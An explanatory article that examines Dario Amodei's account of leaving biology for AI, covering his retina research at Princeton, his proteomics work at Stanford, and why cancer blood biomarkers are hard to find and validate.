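# Why Dario Amodei left biology for AI: his account of biological complexity

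## What Amodei told Nikhil Kamath

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. From 2011 to 2014 he worked at Stanford University's medical school, looking for proteins that could reveal cancer. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that he had left biology because he was "starting to despair that it was too complicated for humans to understand". He thought AI might help people understand it.

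Kamath co-founded Zerodha, an Indian stockbroker, and hosts the interview series People by WTF. He writes in his episode notes that he and Amodei spoke in Bengaluru, where Kamath grew up. The Singju Post (2026), a website that publishes transcripts, dates the episode to 24 February. The Free Press Journal published a news agency's report on the conversation, *‘AI Tsunami’ Is Coming; World Dangerously Underprepared* (2026), a day later. On 16 February, Anthropic (2026) had announced the opening of a Bengaluru office, its second in Asia, and it billed Amodei as a speaker at a summit for software builders in the city that same day. India was by then the second-largest market for the Claude app.

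### The story in order

Kamath opened the conversation, which lasted more than an hour, by asking, "What did you do before founding Anthropic?" Amodei answered in fewer than 300 words.

Amodei began by calling himself "originally a biologist". His first degree was in physics and his doctorate in biophysics, which applies the methods of physics to living things. He wanted to understand biological systems so that he could cure disease, but he noticed how complex they were and began to despair. As an example, he described using mass spectrometry, which identifies and counts molecules by giving them an electric charge and measuring the ratio of their mass to that charge. He was searching for protein biomarkers, proteins whose levels show that a disease is present or how it is developing. He told Kamath that even one protein comes in many versions, because the cell splices its RNA in different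 ways, then modifies the protein chemically, then binds it to other proteins.

While he was still doing this work, he noticed AlexNet, an image-recognition program that in 2012 beat its rivals in a major contest by a wide margin. He recalled thinking that AI was "actually starting to work". He thought it had some things in common with the human brain but could grow larger and might learn "tasks like biology", so it might be the solution. He went to work with the AI researcher Andrew Ng at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and then spent a year at Google. He then joined OpenAI, which was only months old, and by his own account came to run all of its research. He and several colleagues, who had their own idea of how to build AI and what a company should stand for, later left to found Anthropic.

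Kamath later asked whether Amodei had ever taught. Amodei replied that he had meant to become a professor, but that AI research needed a lot of computing power, most of which was in industry. The complexity of proteins therefore explains why he left biology, but not why he left the university.

The wording of the central passage seems reliable, because NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, quotes the sentences on splicing and despair almost exactly as The Singju Post has them. Amodei's answer was very condensed, and left out both the retina, the subject of his doctoral research, and his father's death in 2006. That death turned him from theoretical physics to biology, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025).

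### The career behind the story

"Originally a biologist" most needs correcting, because Amodei started in physics, though "biologist" is a fair description of him by his late twenties. He studied physics as an undergraduate, first at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and then at Stanford. 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a New York Times profile, dates his arrival at Caltech to 2001. He was still formally a physicist at Princeton. The Daily Princetonian's *‘Very sharp, very ambitious’* (2026) describes him as a physics doctoral student in the graduate class of 2011. The Hertz Foundation, a charity that awarded him a fellowship in 2007, lists his doctorate as physics and his field as both biophysics and physics in *Dario Amodei*.

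| Years | Place | Work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2006 | Caltech, then Stanford from 2004 | Bachelor's degree in physics | 凤凰网 for the start |
| 2006–2011 | Princeton | Doctorate on the collective behaviour of neural circuits | Hertz Foundation |
| 2011–2014 | Stanford University School of Medicine | Postdoctoral research on proteins and cancer biomarkers | Hertz Foundation |
| November 2014–2015 | Baidu | Neural networks for speech recognition | Big Technology |
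| 2015–2016 | Google Brain, Google's AI laboratory | Ten months of research on neural networks | Big Technology |
| 2016–December 2020 | OpenAI | AI safety, then the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Big Technology |
| 2021 onwards | Anthropic | Co-founder and chief executive | Big Technology |

Accounts of Amodei's work at Stanford differ. The Hertz Foundation says he applied mass spectrometry to models of the proteome (all the proteins in a cell) and to the search for cancer biomarkers. ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026) repeats Anthropic's description, which is that he applied machine learning to biomedical data. These could both be true, but on Anthropic's wording he had already partly moved into AI before he left biology, and the change looks more gradual than it does in the podcast. The short biography on Amodei's website goes straight from Stanford to Google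 Brain and omits Baidu, where he first worked on AI full time.

### Genes, proteins and neural networks

Amodei took a good deal of biology for granted in his answer. A gene is a stretch of DNA, which is a long chain made from four kinds of chemical unit, written as the letters A, C, G and T. Most of the genes that matter here hold instructions for making a protein, and humans have roughly 20,000 such genes. To use a gene, the cell copies it into RNA, a similar but shorter-lived molecule. It then splices the copy, which means cutting out some sections and joining the rest. By keeping different sections, the cell can make several proteins from one gene.

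A molecular machine called the ribosome reads the finished RNA three letters at a time. RNA has four letters, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible triplets, more than enough to specify the 20 standard amino acids, the small molecules that the ribosome links into a chain. The chain folds into a particular shape and becomes a working protein, such as an enzyme that digests food or an antibody that sticks to a virus. The cell may then alter the protein further, for example through phosphorylation, which Amodei mentioned. Phosphorylation adds a phosphate group, which often switches the protein on or off.

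A peptide is also a chain of amino acids, but a short one, by convention up to about 50 amino acids long. Laboratories that use mass spectrometry usually cut proteins into peptides with an enzyme, measure the peptides, and infer which proteins they came from.

Troponin is an example of an effective biomarker. It is a protein normally found inside heart muscle, which leaks it into the blood when damaged. A rising level of troponin in a patient with chest pain is therefore strong evidence of a heart attack. Amodei was looking for a comparable biomarker for cancer.

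The computing side of the story rests on the neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, where an ordinary program depends on rules that somebody wrote out. The network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and puts the total through a fixed function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

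The *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights, and *b* is one more adjustable number. The function *f* makes the result nonlinear, so many units together can represent relationships far more complex than a straight line. In image recognition, the first inputs are the pixels' brightness values, and the last layer produces a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "lorry".

Training finds good weights, starting from random ones. The program runs an example with a known answer through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. It then uses calculus to find the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Finally, it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

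For example, in a network with a single weight of 0.5, an input of 2 gives an output of 1. If the right answer is 3 and the loss is the square of the error, the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. Its slope is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, which is negative, so raising the weight will reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the weight goes up by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, to 0.9. The output becomes 1.8 and the loss drops to 1.44. AlexNet's training repeated steps like this one over about 1.2 million photographs and some 60 million weights.

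A researcher can apply the same procedure to protein sequences or mass spectrometer readings as well as photographs, provided there are enough examples, so a biologist had some reason to take an interest in a contest about naming the objects in pictures. Amodei misspoke when he called AlexNet "one of the first neural nets", because researchers had been building them since the 1950s. NDTV more accurately describes it as one of the first to outperform traditional methods in image recognition.

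### Autobiography, biology and AI

Amodei's answer to Kamath mixes claims that need different kinds of evidence. Some are autobiographical. He says he moved because biology had come to look hopeless for unaided humans and neural networks had begun to look promising. His papers, the dates of his jobs and his colleagues' memories can support or undermine that account, though none of them gives direct access to his motives. He was also speaking more than eleven years after the move. People tend to remember their reasons as neater than they were after that long, and in the podcast each step of his account leads directly to the next.

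Biology may not be beyond human understanding, even if Amodei sincerely despaired of it. One researcher's frustration after a few years in a difficult field is weak evidence for a limit on the whole species. If understanding biology means that one person can keep every protein in a cell in mind at once, then it is beyond us, but that is not very interesting. It is a much bolder claim that no community of scientists, with computers and a division of labour, could ever explain cells well enough to predict what a drug will do. Amodei may have meant something in between, a worry about the pace of progress, since he had told Big Technology that the work seemed to need "hundreds, thousands of human researchers". Even the bolder claim would not show that humans are unable to cure disease, which was his original goal, because medicine has often managed with partial understanding. Doctors used aspirin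 for decades before anyone worked out how it acts.

Amodei also suggested that AI can do what humans cannot, though in the interview he described this as a thought he had had at the time and qualified it with a "maybe". This claim too has a weaker and a stronger form, because a network can predict correctly what a protein will do without helping anyone understand why. Amodei made this point himself in an April 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He wrote that AI had improved the prediction of DNA and protein sequence data, but that the predicted patterns were often hard for humans to understand and "don't impart biological insight". AI of that kind might produce cures and still leave biology too complicated for humans to understand, which was his original complaint.

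Amodei now has a financial interest in his story, because his company sells the kind of technology that the story presents as the answer to biology's complexity. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation well above $1.5 trillion. ABC News reports that each of the seven founders held between 3.6% and 3.7% of the voting common shares and planned to sell a small part of them. The interest extends to biology, since he told Kamath that companies working on biological discovery build their products on Claude, and that biotech was "about to have a renaissance". When Kamath said that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good, Amodei asked to be judged by what his company does. His financial interest is a good reason to check the story against records from the time, but it isn't evidence that the story is false. He did his protein research at Stanford before he had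 an AI company to promote, and he left for Baidu six years before Anthropic existed.

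## From theoretical physics to the retina

Amodei moved from theoretical physics to biology because his father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long illness. Amodei was then at the start of his doctorate at Princeton. According to Big Technology, he hoped to do something about human disease by working in biology.

Within four years of the death, a new treatment took the illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable. Amodei said that whoever found the cure had saved many people "but could have saved even more". Big Technology describes the illness only as "rare", so the two percentages are hard to check. If they are right, human researchers solved the problem fairly quickly. The experience gave Amodei a reason to want faster science, but it didn't yet suggest that biology was beyond human understanding.

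Sources disagree about the date of the death. A 2025 Bloomberg Businessweek profile puts it in Amodei's teens, which would mean 2003 at the latest, since he was born in 1983. The later date of 2006 has better support. 凤凰网 also gives that year, when Amodei was 23 and a doctoral student. Bloomberg Businessweek's own chronology fits 2006 too, because it has him finishing his physics degree that year and only then turning to the biological uses of physics. An obituary would be stronger evidence than a count of magazine profiles, but a death in his teens would not explain the timing of that switch.

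Amodei still tells the story in public. *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026) describes him telling it in New York on 19 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. He said AI could help scientists find the next such treatment sooner.

### Why he studied salamander eyes

Amodei, who wanted to cure disease, started with the retina because he was looking for a piece of the nervous system in which he could record every cell and perhaps work out what each one was doing. He had no special interest in eyes. Stephanie Palmer, who was at Princeton with him, told Big Technology that he "wasn't trying to be an ophthalmologist".

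The retina is a thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Light-sensitive cells pass their signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to the ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. Ganglion cells signal with spikes, brief pulses of voltage. The brain gets all its visual information from these spikes, so recording every ganglion cell in a patch of retina captures everything that patch sends to the brain.

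The patch can also be small. Each spot in the field of view corresponds to one area of the retina, and in the salamander, two ganglion cells carry overlapping information only if they are within about 200 micrometres of each other. A circle with that radius contains roughly 200 ganglion cells, which is few enough to record at once but enough to behave in ways that nobody could predict by studying them one at a time.

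Salamanders also have practical advantages, which *What the salamander eye has been telling the vision scientist's brain* (Rozenblit and Gollisch, 2020) traces through more than a century of research. Salamander cells are unusually large. The light-sensitive part of a salamander's photoreceptor is 10 to 13 micrometres across, compared with 1 or 2 in a mouse. The retina also keeps responding to light for a long time after removal from the animal. Amodei had to remove the retinas himself. A vegetarian since childhood, he told Bloomberg Businessweek that he "wasn't thrilled by the animal rights implications".

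### The sensor

Amodei worked in the laboratory of Michael Berry, a Princeton neuroscientist. Existing electrode arrays were either too sparse to catch every cell or too small to cover the whole patch of retina. Dissatisfied with them, Amodei helped invent a better one, which was unusual for a student in that laboratory. *Mapping a Complete Neural Population in the Retina* described the result in October 2012, with Amodei and Olivier Marre as equal first authors. The paper credits Amodei with helping to design the research, do the experiments and write them up, but not with analysing the data.

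The array had 252 electrodes, each 6 micrometres wide, on a square grid with 30 micrometres between neighbours. It covered 450 by 450 micrometres, enough for the whole group of cells that share information. An earlier array had the same spacing but only 30 electrodes. The new array's wires were 2 micrometres wide, which is coarse for chip-making, so the team could print the whole pattern with a single mask on ordinary equipment. Some earlier arrays had needed several masks or an electron beam. The team made the electrodes and wires from indium tin oxide, a conductor whose transparency later proved useful.

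For each recording, a researcher removed the retina in darkness, pressed the ganglion cells against the electrodes and kept the tissue alive in an oxygenated salt solution. The electrodes measured the voltage 10,000 times a second. It was hard to tell which cell had produced which spike, because one spike shows up on many electrodes and neighbouring cells often fire together, so their signals add up.

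The team's software first grouped similar-looking spikes and took the typical voltage pattern of each group as a template for one cell. It then went through the recording, found the template that best matched the signal, subtracted it, and looked for another match in what was left. Repeating this allowed it to separate overlapping spikes. People still checked the results and typically had to split about a fifth of the templates by hand. To test the method, the researchers added artificial spikes to a real recording at known times. For spikes as large as those of 93% of the cells, the software missed or falsely detected at most a few in a hundred.

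Because the array was transparent, the researchers could also check how many cells the software had missed. They filled the ganglion cells with a fluorescent dye through the optic nerve, then photographed them in place. In one retina they counted 242 dyed cells above the array, of which the software had found 228, or 94%. In a second recording, it found about 80%. Marre and colleagues also found that about 8% of the cells had no measurable receptive field, the region of the image to which a cell normally responds, yet responded reliably to films and moving bars. They might have missed this with a sparser array.

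Arrays have since grown much larger. *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* describes a 2017 experiment on mouse retina in which 34,187 electrodes detected spikes at once.

Amodei's thesis is titled *Network-Scale Electrophysiology: Measuring and Understanding the Collective Behavior of Neural Circuits*. It won the Hertz Thesis Prize in 2011 or 2012 (the Hertz Foundation's page about him lists both years). Berry told Big Technology that Amodei was the most talented graduate student he had ever had, but that his interest in technology and teamwork made him a poor fit for a system that rewards individual achievement.

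### A model of 100 neurons

The Princeton group used the array for the "measuring" in the thesis title and statistical mechanics for the "understanding". Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that explains how large numbers of simple parts, such as the atoms in a magnet, behave together. *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (Tkačik, Marre and colleagues, 2013) applied it to a recording from the new kind of array. Amodei was the third of six authors, who also included Berry, the neuroscientist Elad Schneidman and the physicist William Bialek.

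They projected a 19-second film of fish and water plants onto a salamander retina 297 times, and kept the 160 cells whose recordings were most stable. They divided the recordings into 20-millisecond slices and scored each cell +1 if it spiked during a slice and −1 if it was silent. The state of 100 cells in one slice was therefore a string of 100 pluses and minuses.

Each cell has two possible states, so 100 cells have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible patterns. At 50 slices a second, seeing every pattern once would take at least 8 × 10²⁰ years, about 60 billion times the age of the universe. The researchers had 283,041 slices. That was enough to estimate the probability of each pattern by counting for 10 cells, which have only 1,024 patterns, but far too few for 100 cells.

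They could measure averages, however. The 100 cells have 100 average spike rates and 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairwise correlations, for a total of 5,050 numbers. Many probability distributions would reproduce those numbers, so the researchers chose the one with the most entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so a fair coin has more than a loaded one. The maximum entropy distribution therefore adds the least structure beyond what the researchers measured.

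For example, suppose three cells each spike in 10% of slices, and each pair spikes together in 3%, compared with 1% if the cells were independent. All three could then spike together in anywhere from 0% to 3% of slices. The maximum entropy distribution predicts about 1.5%, which an experimenter can check against the recording.

For *N* cells, the full model in the paper is:

*P*(σ) = (1/*Z*) exp[ Σᵢ *h*ᵢσᵢ + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *J*ᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ + *V*(*K*) ]

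Here σ is a whole pattern, *P*(σ) is its probability, and σᵢ is +1 or −1 for cell *i*. *h*ᵢ is that cell's own tendency to spike, and *J*ᵢⱼ is the coupling between cells *i* and *j*. A positive coupling makes patterns in which the two cells do the same thing more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The ½ corrects for the sum counting every pair twice. *K* is the number of cells that spike in the slice, and *V*(*K*) raises or lowers the probability based only on that number. *Z* is the sum of the exponential over all 2ᴺ patterns, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A computer adjusts the *h*'s, the *J*'s and *V* until the model's averages match the measured ones.

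Without *V*, this is the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets, with spiking and silent cells in place of atoms that point up or down. It also resembles the model of memory that the physicist John Hopfield proposed in a classic 1982 paper on artificial neural networks. Amodei's doctoral research was therefore already close to the mathematics of AI.

The group left out *V* at first. *Spin glass models for a network of real neurons* (Tkačik, Schneidman and colleagues, 2009) fitted a purely pairwise model to 40 cells and used it to generate artificial networks of 120. When the new array provided recordings from real networks of that size, the pairwise model proved slightly wrong from about 40 cells upwards. At 100 cells, its estimate of how often all the cells are silent together was off by nearly a factor of three. The obvious repair, adding correlations among triplets of cells,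 was impractical because there are far too many triplets. Matching the distribution of *K* needs only about one more number per cell.

| Cells | Possible patterns | Spike rates and pairs | Added by *K* | Added by triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 55 | about 10 | 120 |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 820 | about 40 | 9,880 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 5,050 | about 100 | 161,700 |
| 120 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 7,260 | about 120 | 280,840 |

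### How well the model worked

Tkačik and colleagues fitted the model to 360 groups of cells, 30 at each of twelve sizes from 10 to 120. They held back some showings of the film and found that the pairwise model described those as well as the ones used for fitting, even for the largest groups. The fuller model passed the same check, so neither was just fitting noise.

The model also predicted statistics that the researchers had not fitted, including triplet correlations, where its errors were about half those of the pairwise model. For groups of 120 cells, it also predicted the spread of common and rare patterns, matching the recording across more than 90% of the patterns that occurred. About a tenth of the observed patterns were so improbable that each should appear only about once in 50 years. Rare patterns still appear all the time because there are so many of them.

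In groups of 40 cells, ten cells spiked together about 10,000 times more often than they would have if the cells were independent. Using only the other cells' activity and no information about the film, the researchers could also predict when a single cell would spike. For 120 cells, these predictions had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the cell's real firing rate. A group of 100 cells almost never produced exactly the same pattern at the same point in two showings, but the patterns fell into clusters, and the same moment of the film nearly always produced a pattern from the same cluster.

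Because of this structure, only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns occur regularly. The researchers estimated the entropy of 120 cells at about 20 bits, which corresponds to roughly a million patterns out of a possible 10³⁶.

The pairwise model began to fail for large networks, as critics had predicted, but one modest addition fixed this. The critics had also argued that pairwise models worked only because the correlations in small groups were weak, but the fitted couplings were too strong and widespread for that explanation to hold.

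### What the model leaves out

Physicists had found a compact description of a system with an astronomical number of possible states. Amodei later complained about proteins partly because they, too, come in so many versions, but the retina shows that a huge number of possibilities does not by itself make a system impossible to understand. The retina was a favourable case, though, because the array recorded nearly every cell, each cell had only two states, and the researchers could replay the same film hundreds of times.

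The model's roughly 5,000 fitted numbers also fall far short of explaining the retina. The model gives the probability of each pattern, but not how the retina's wiring produces it or what information it carries to the brain about the fish. It treats each slice separately, so it leaves out the order of the patterns. Tkačik and colleagues warn that a coupling *J*ᵢⱼ need not correspond to a physical connection, because two cells can influence each other through cells that are not in the model. They also say that a different choice of measurements might work as well, and they describe building a model as the first step in the research. The model is even further from what a doctor needs, because it doesn't show what goes wrong in a diseased eye or how to repair it.

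Later researchers have made some progress on what the patterns are for. *Error-Robust Modes of the Retinal Population Code* (2016) describes a model that sorts the activity of about 150 salamander ganglion cells into a modest number of collective modes. The modes carried detailed information about the image and were far more consistent across repeated showings than exact spike patterns. That could help the brain read the signal correctly even when individual cells misfire. *A Tractable Method for Describing Complex Couplings between Neurons and Population Rate* (2016) models how the spiking of each of 160 salamander cells depends on the activity of the whole group.

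*Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (Meshulam and Bialek, 2024) is the broadest assessment of this work and covers two decades of it. It reports that maximum entropy models have in some cases made extraordinarily accurate predictions, and that simple models sometimes do better than complicated ones with more biological detail. Success depends on how densely an experiment samples the network, which supports Amodei's decision to build a better sensor first. Bialek helped to develop the method, so his enthusiasm is to be expected, but he and Meshulam still treat it as an open question how far the early successes generalise, and write that it is "too soon to claim that we have a theory of the brain".

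## Why a blood protein that reveals cancer is hard to find

At Princeton, Amodei could press a small piece of retina against his electrodes and record nearly every cell in it. He had no method as convenient for the work he took up at Stanford in 2011. As a postdoctoral researcher in Parag Mallick's group, according to Big Technology, he studied proteins in and around tumours to detect metastatic cells, which spread from the original tumour to other organs. Ideally, a protein that reveals these cells would also leak into the blood, which a doctor can sample cheaply and repeatedly.

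Mallick's group is still working on the problem. On the Mallick Lab website, the group asks readers to imagine finding a tumour the size of a grain of rice from a blood sample, while every other tissue in the body releases molecules into the same blood. The group writes that "we don't yet have good answers" to most questions such as how much of the tumour's signal reaches the blood and which proteins get trapped or cleared away first.

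### What Amodei published there

The Mallick Lab lists four papers that Amodei co-wrote, and none reports a new biomarker. Three are about the tools of mass spectrometry. The first, from 2012, presents software that can read data from different manufacturers' instruments. The last, *Improving Precursor Selectivity in Data-Independent Acquisition Using Overlapping Windows* (Amodei, Egertson and colleagues, 2019), uses yeast and cow proteins to test a new way of running a mass spectrometer.

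The fourth paper concerns metastasis, but it measures cells rather than proteins. In *Characterizing deformability and surface friction of cancer cells*, Byun, Son and colleagues (2013) used a vibrating silicon beam containing a channel that narrows to 6 micrometres, so cancer cells had to squeeze through. A cell in the channel lowers the beam's frequency by an amount that depends on the cell's mass and position. The researchers could therefore weigh each cell and measure how fast it entered the narrow section and how fast it slid through.

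The researchers compared three pairs of lung cancer cell lines, each with one line that spreads more readily than the other. In every pair, the more metastatic cells passed through the device faster than other cells of the same mass. They seemed softer, and some also had less friction with its walls. Amodei analysed data and helped write the paper. The device could pick out tumour cells that the researchers had added to blood, and it processed about 100,000 cells an hour. A millilitre of blood contains several million white cells alone, so checking one millilitre would take days.

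Amodei may have searched for biomarkers and found nothing worth publishing, which was the usual outcome in this field. Or he may have decided, as he had with the retina, that better tools had to come first. The publications are consistent with either explanation.

### How little of a tumour reaches the blood

The concentrations of proteins in plasma, the liquid part of blood, span an enormous range. In *The Human Plasma Proteome*, Anderson and Anderson (2002) report that albumin, the most abundant plasma protein, is present at 35 to 50 milligrams per millilitre. Interleukin-6, a signalling protein that hospitals also measure, is normally present at no more than about 5 picograms per millilitre, so albumin is around 10 billion times as concentrated. A mass spectrometer covers only part of that range in one run, so the common proteins tend to hide the rare ones.

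A rough calculation shows how dilute a small tumour's proteins would be in the blood. A tumour the size of a grain of rice weighs about 20 milligrams and contains perhaps 3 milligrams of protein. If one protein makes up a ten-thousandth of that, the tumour holds 300 nanograms of it. An adult has about 3 litres of plasma, so even if the tumour released all of it at once, the concentration would be only 0.1 nanograms per millilitre, about 400 million times lower than albumin's. The actual concentration would be lower still, because tumours release the protein gradually and the body keeps clearing it.

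Mallick's group had measured the leakage in mice by the time Amodei arrived. In *Impact of Protein Stability, Cellular Localization, and Abundance on Proteomic Detection*, Fang, Kani and colleagues (2011) implanted human cancer cells in mice, so that any distinctly human protein in a mouse's blood had to come from the tumour. They identified 2,487 human proteins in the tumours but found only 119 of these, about 5%, in the plasma. The tumours were also large, at 4% to 10% of the animals' body mass, equivalent to 3 to 7 kilograms in a 70-kilogram person.

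Proteins that work outside the cell were seven times as likely to turn up in plasma as other proteins of similar abundance and stability. Tumour size mattered more than the researchers expected. Tumours about a third as large produced a signal in the blood 16 times weaker. But the smaller tumours were small because of a cancer drug, which weakens the comparison. Fang and colleagues found no general change in the tumours' protein content, but the drug might still have altered how the cells released proteins or how the mice cleared them.

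A later mouse experiment gives more reason for hope. *Plasma proteome of growing tumors* (2023) describes combinations of plasma proteins that revealed ovarian tumours larger than 0.03 cubic millimetres, breast tumours larger than 3.4 and colon tumours larger than 15 (about the size of a grain of rice). But a mouse has only about a millilitre of plasma, so a person's plasma would dilute the proteins from a tumour of the same size about 3,000 times more. The researchers could also compare each animal's blood with a sample from the day the experiment began, while doctors rarely have such an earlier sample from a patient.

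### From candidate to clinical test

Researchers usually start with discovery, measuring thousands of proteins in a few patients and a few healthy people and listing those whose levels differ. They then verify the best few dozen candidates in fresh samples with a more precise method. Next, in validation, they measure one protein or a small panel in thousands of people like those who would take the test. A company must then turn the measurement into a test that hospital laboratories can run reliably and regulators will approve. Finally, a trial has to show that people who take the test do better than people who don't. Barker, Alba and colleagues, including Mallick, put the cost of the whole path at more than $100 million in *An Inflection Point in Cancer Protein Biomarkers* (2023).

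Discovery studies involve few patients because each sample takes so much work. *Identification of Multiple Novel Protein Biomarkers Shed by Human Serous Ovarian Tumors* (2013) describes pooling plasma from four mice, splitting it into 180 fractions, and collecting more than 1.1 million spectra to identify 268 human proteins with confidence. The list of proteins also depends on the software. In *Bioinformatic challenges for proteomic biomarkers of cancer*, Tabb and Liebler (2011) warned that different programs identify different peptides from the same kind of experiment, and that tools for comparing patients with controls can disagree even on identical data.

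Very few candidate proteins become approved cancer tests. *A List of Candidate Cancer Biomarkers for Targeted Proteomics* (Polanski and Anderson, 2006) lists 1,261 proteins that researchers had linked to human cancer. US regulators had approved tests for nine of them, or 0.7%, as tumour markers. Barker and colleagues say that about 1% of published biomarkers reach clinical use and that most never enter development. Better measurement has not changed this much so far. By 2022, a US National Cancer Institute programme had validated more than 3,500 mass spectrometry assays covering 1,742 proteins, yet the number of approved cancer biomarkers had barely changed in decades.

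Approval doesn't show that a test is useful, either. In 1986, regulators approved a test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein made by the prostate, and American doctors were using it widely by the early 1990s. Inflammation and injury also raise PSA, so many men without cancer tested positive. Others had surgery or radiotherapy for cancers that would never have harmed them. Barker and colleagues report that by 2009, unnecessary follow-up testing was costing over $750 million a year.

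### False leads and false alarms

Many of the candidates that later fail are chance findings. Suppose a laboratory measures 1,000 proteins that have nothing to do with cancer, and keeps every one that differs between patients and healthy people at *p* < 0.05. Chance alone produces a difference that large one time in twenty, so about 50 proteins (1,000 × 0.05) will look like biomarkers.

If there are also ten real biomarkers, a study large enough to detect each with a probability of 80% will produce 58 candidates, of which eight are real and 50 are false. A smaller study that detects each with a probability of 30% will find only three real ones, so 94% of its 53 candidates will be false. Testing a second, independent set of samples removes most of the false leads, because only two or three of the 50 should pass again. But repetition removes only chance errors. If staff leave the patients'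 blood standing for longer than the controls' blood in both sets, a protein that breaks down at room temperature will pass both tests.

A real biomarker can still fail as a screening test if the disease is rare. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity, meaning it detects 90% of people with the disease, and 95% specificity, meaning it correctly clears 95% of people without it. About 1 in 2,500 older women has ovarian cancer, so 100,000 of them would include about 40 cases. The test would detect 36 of those cases, but it would also give a false alarm to 5% of the other 99,960 women, or 4,998 of them. Of the 5,034 women with a positive result, 0.7% would have cancer.

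| Cases per 100,000 | Specificity | Cases found | False alarms | Positives that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 36 | 4,998 | 0.7% |
| 40 | 99% | 36 | 1,000 | 3.5% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 36 | 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 900 | 99 | 90% |

Sensitivity is 90% in every row, and the results differ mostly because of specificity and how common the disease is. This is one reason companies now prefer tests that look for dozens of cancers at once. Amodei's aim was less exposed to this problem than screening is, because hidden spread is fairly common among patients who already have a tumour. If 200 patients in 1,000 have it, the same test finds 180 of them and raises 40 false alarms, so 82% of its positives are real.

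### The ovarian cancer test that detected the experiment

The most notorious failure in the field began with a result that looked almost perfect. Women whose ovarian cancer is found early usually survive, but most cases are found after the disease has spread. In February 2002, Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues reported in *Use of proteomic patterns in serum to identify ovarian cancer* that they could detect the disease from a drop of blood. They ran serum, which is plasma without its clotting proteins, through a mass spectrometer and used software to find patterns in the spectra, rather than looking for a known protein. Each spectrum had intensities at about 15,000 values of m/z, the ratio of an ion's mass to its charge.

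The researchers trained the software on samples from 50 women with ovarian cancer and 50 without it, and it selected a pattern of five mass-to-charge (m/z) values. They tested the pattern on samples from 116 other women. It identified all 50 cancers, including 18 at the earliest stage, and correctly classified 63 of the 66 women without cancer. They reported that 94% of the positive results were correct, but 43% of the women in this test had cancer. In a population where 1 woman in 2,500 has ovarian cancer, a test with the same accuracy would be correct in less than 1% of its positive results.

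The group put its spectra online, including those from later experiments, so outsiders could check them. Sorace and Zhan (2003), in *A data review and re-assessment of ovarian cancer serum proteomic profiling*, found that they could separate patients from controls in one of the later data sets using m/z values of about 2.8 and 245. No protein produces a signal at 2.8, since even the smallest amino acid has a mass of 75. The signal there had to come from the instrument or sample handling, so the patient and control samples must have differed in some way unrelated to cancer.

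Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004) compared three of the group's data sets in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*. They found signs that the researchers had changed their procedure partway through one experiment. In another, background noise alone could distinguish the cancer samples from the healthy ones. Patterns that worked well in one data set failed in the others. Baggerly and his colleagues concluded that much of the apparent signal could have come from sample processing. The original researchers disputed parts of this criticism, but nobody turned the pattern into a reliable test. A company had planned to sell a test called OvaCheck in 2004, but the US Food and Drug Administration told the company it needed approval first, and the test never went on general sale.

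In a safer design, researchers take blood from healthy people, store every sample the same way and wait to see who develops cancer. The Institute for Systems Biology in Seattle, where Mallick once trained, notes that such samples are rare but can reveal early signals. Its researchers used some to identify the protein CEACAM5 as a possible early warning of metastasis. CEACAM5 is another name for carcinoembryonic antigen, which doctors have measured in cancer patients since the 1970s.

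### Recent screening trials

One protein test, the much-criticised PSA test, has now been shown to save lives when used for screening. In October 2025, Roobol and colleagues published *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening*, with 23 years of results from about 162,000 men. Deaths from prostate cancer were 13% lower among the men invited for screening. Screening prevented one death for every 456 men invited, or one for every 12 extra men diagnosed.

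The largest recent trial tested Galleri, a blood test made by the American company GRAIL. Galleri looks for DNA that tumours have shed, as Newswav explains, rather than proteins. In GRAIL's PATHFINDER 2 study, also presented in October 2025, the test had a low false-alarm rate, with a specificity of 99.6%, and 62% of the people with a positive result had cancer. But it missed about 60% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year.

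The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* (2026) describes the NHS-Galleri trial as the first randomised trial of a blood test for many cancers. Researchers took three yearly blood samples from about 142,000 people in England and compared Galleri plus normal screening with normal screening alone. They hoped Galleri would reduce diagnoses at stages III and IV, the two most advanced, in 12 types of cancer, but it did not. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) gives the rate of these diagnoses in the Galleri group as 1.03 times that in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.14, which is compatible with either a modest reduction or a modest increase.

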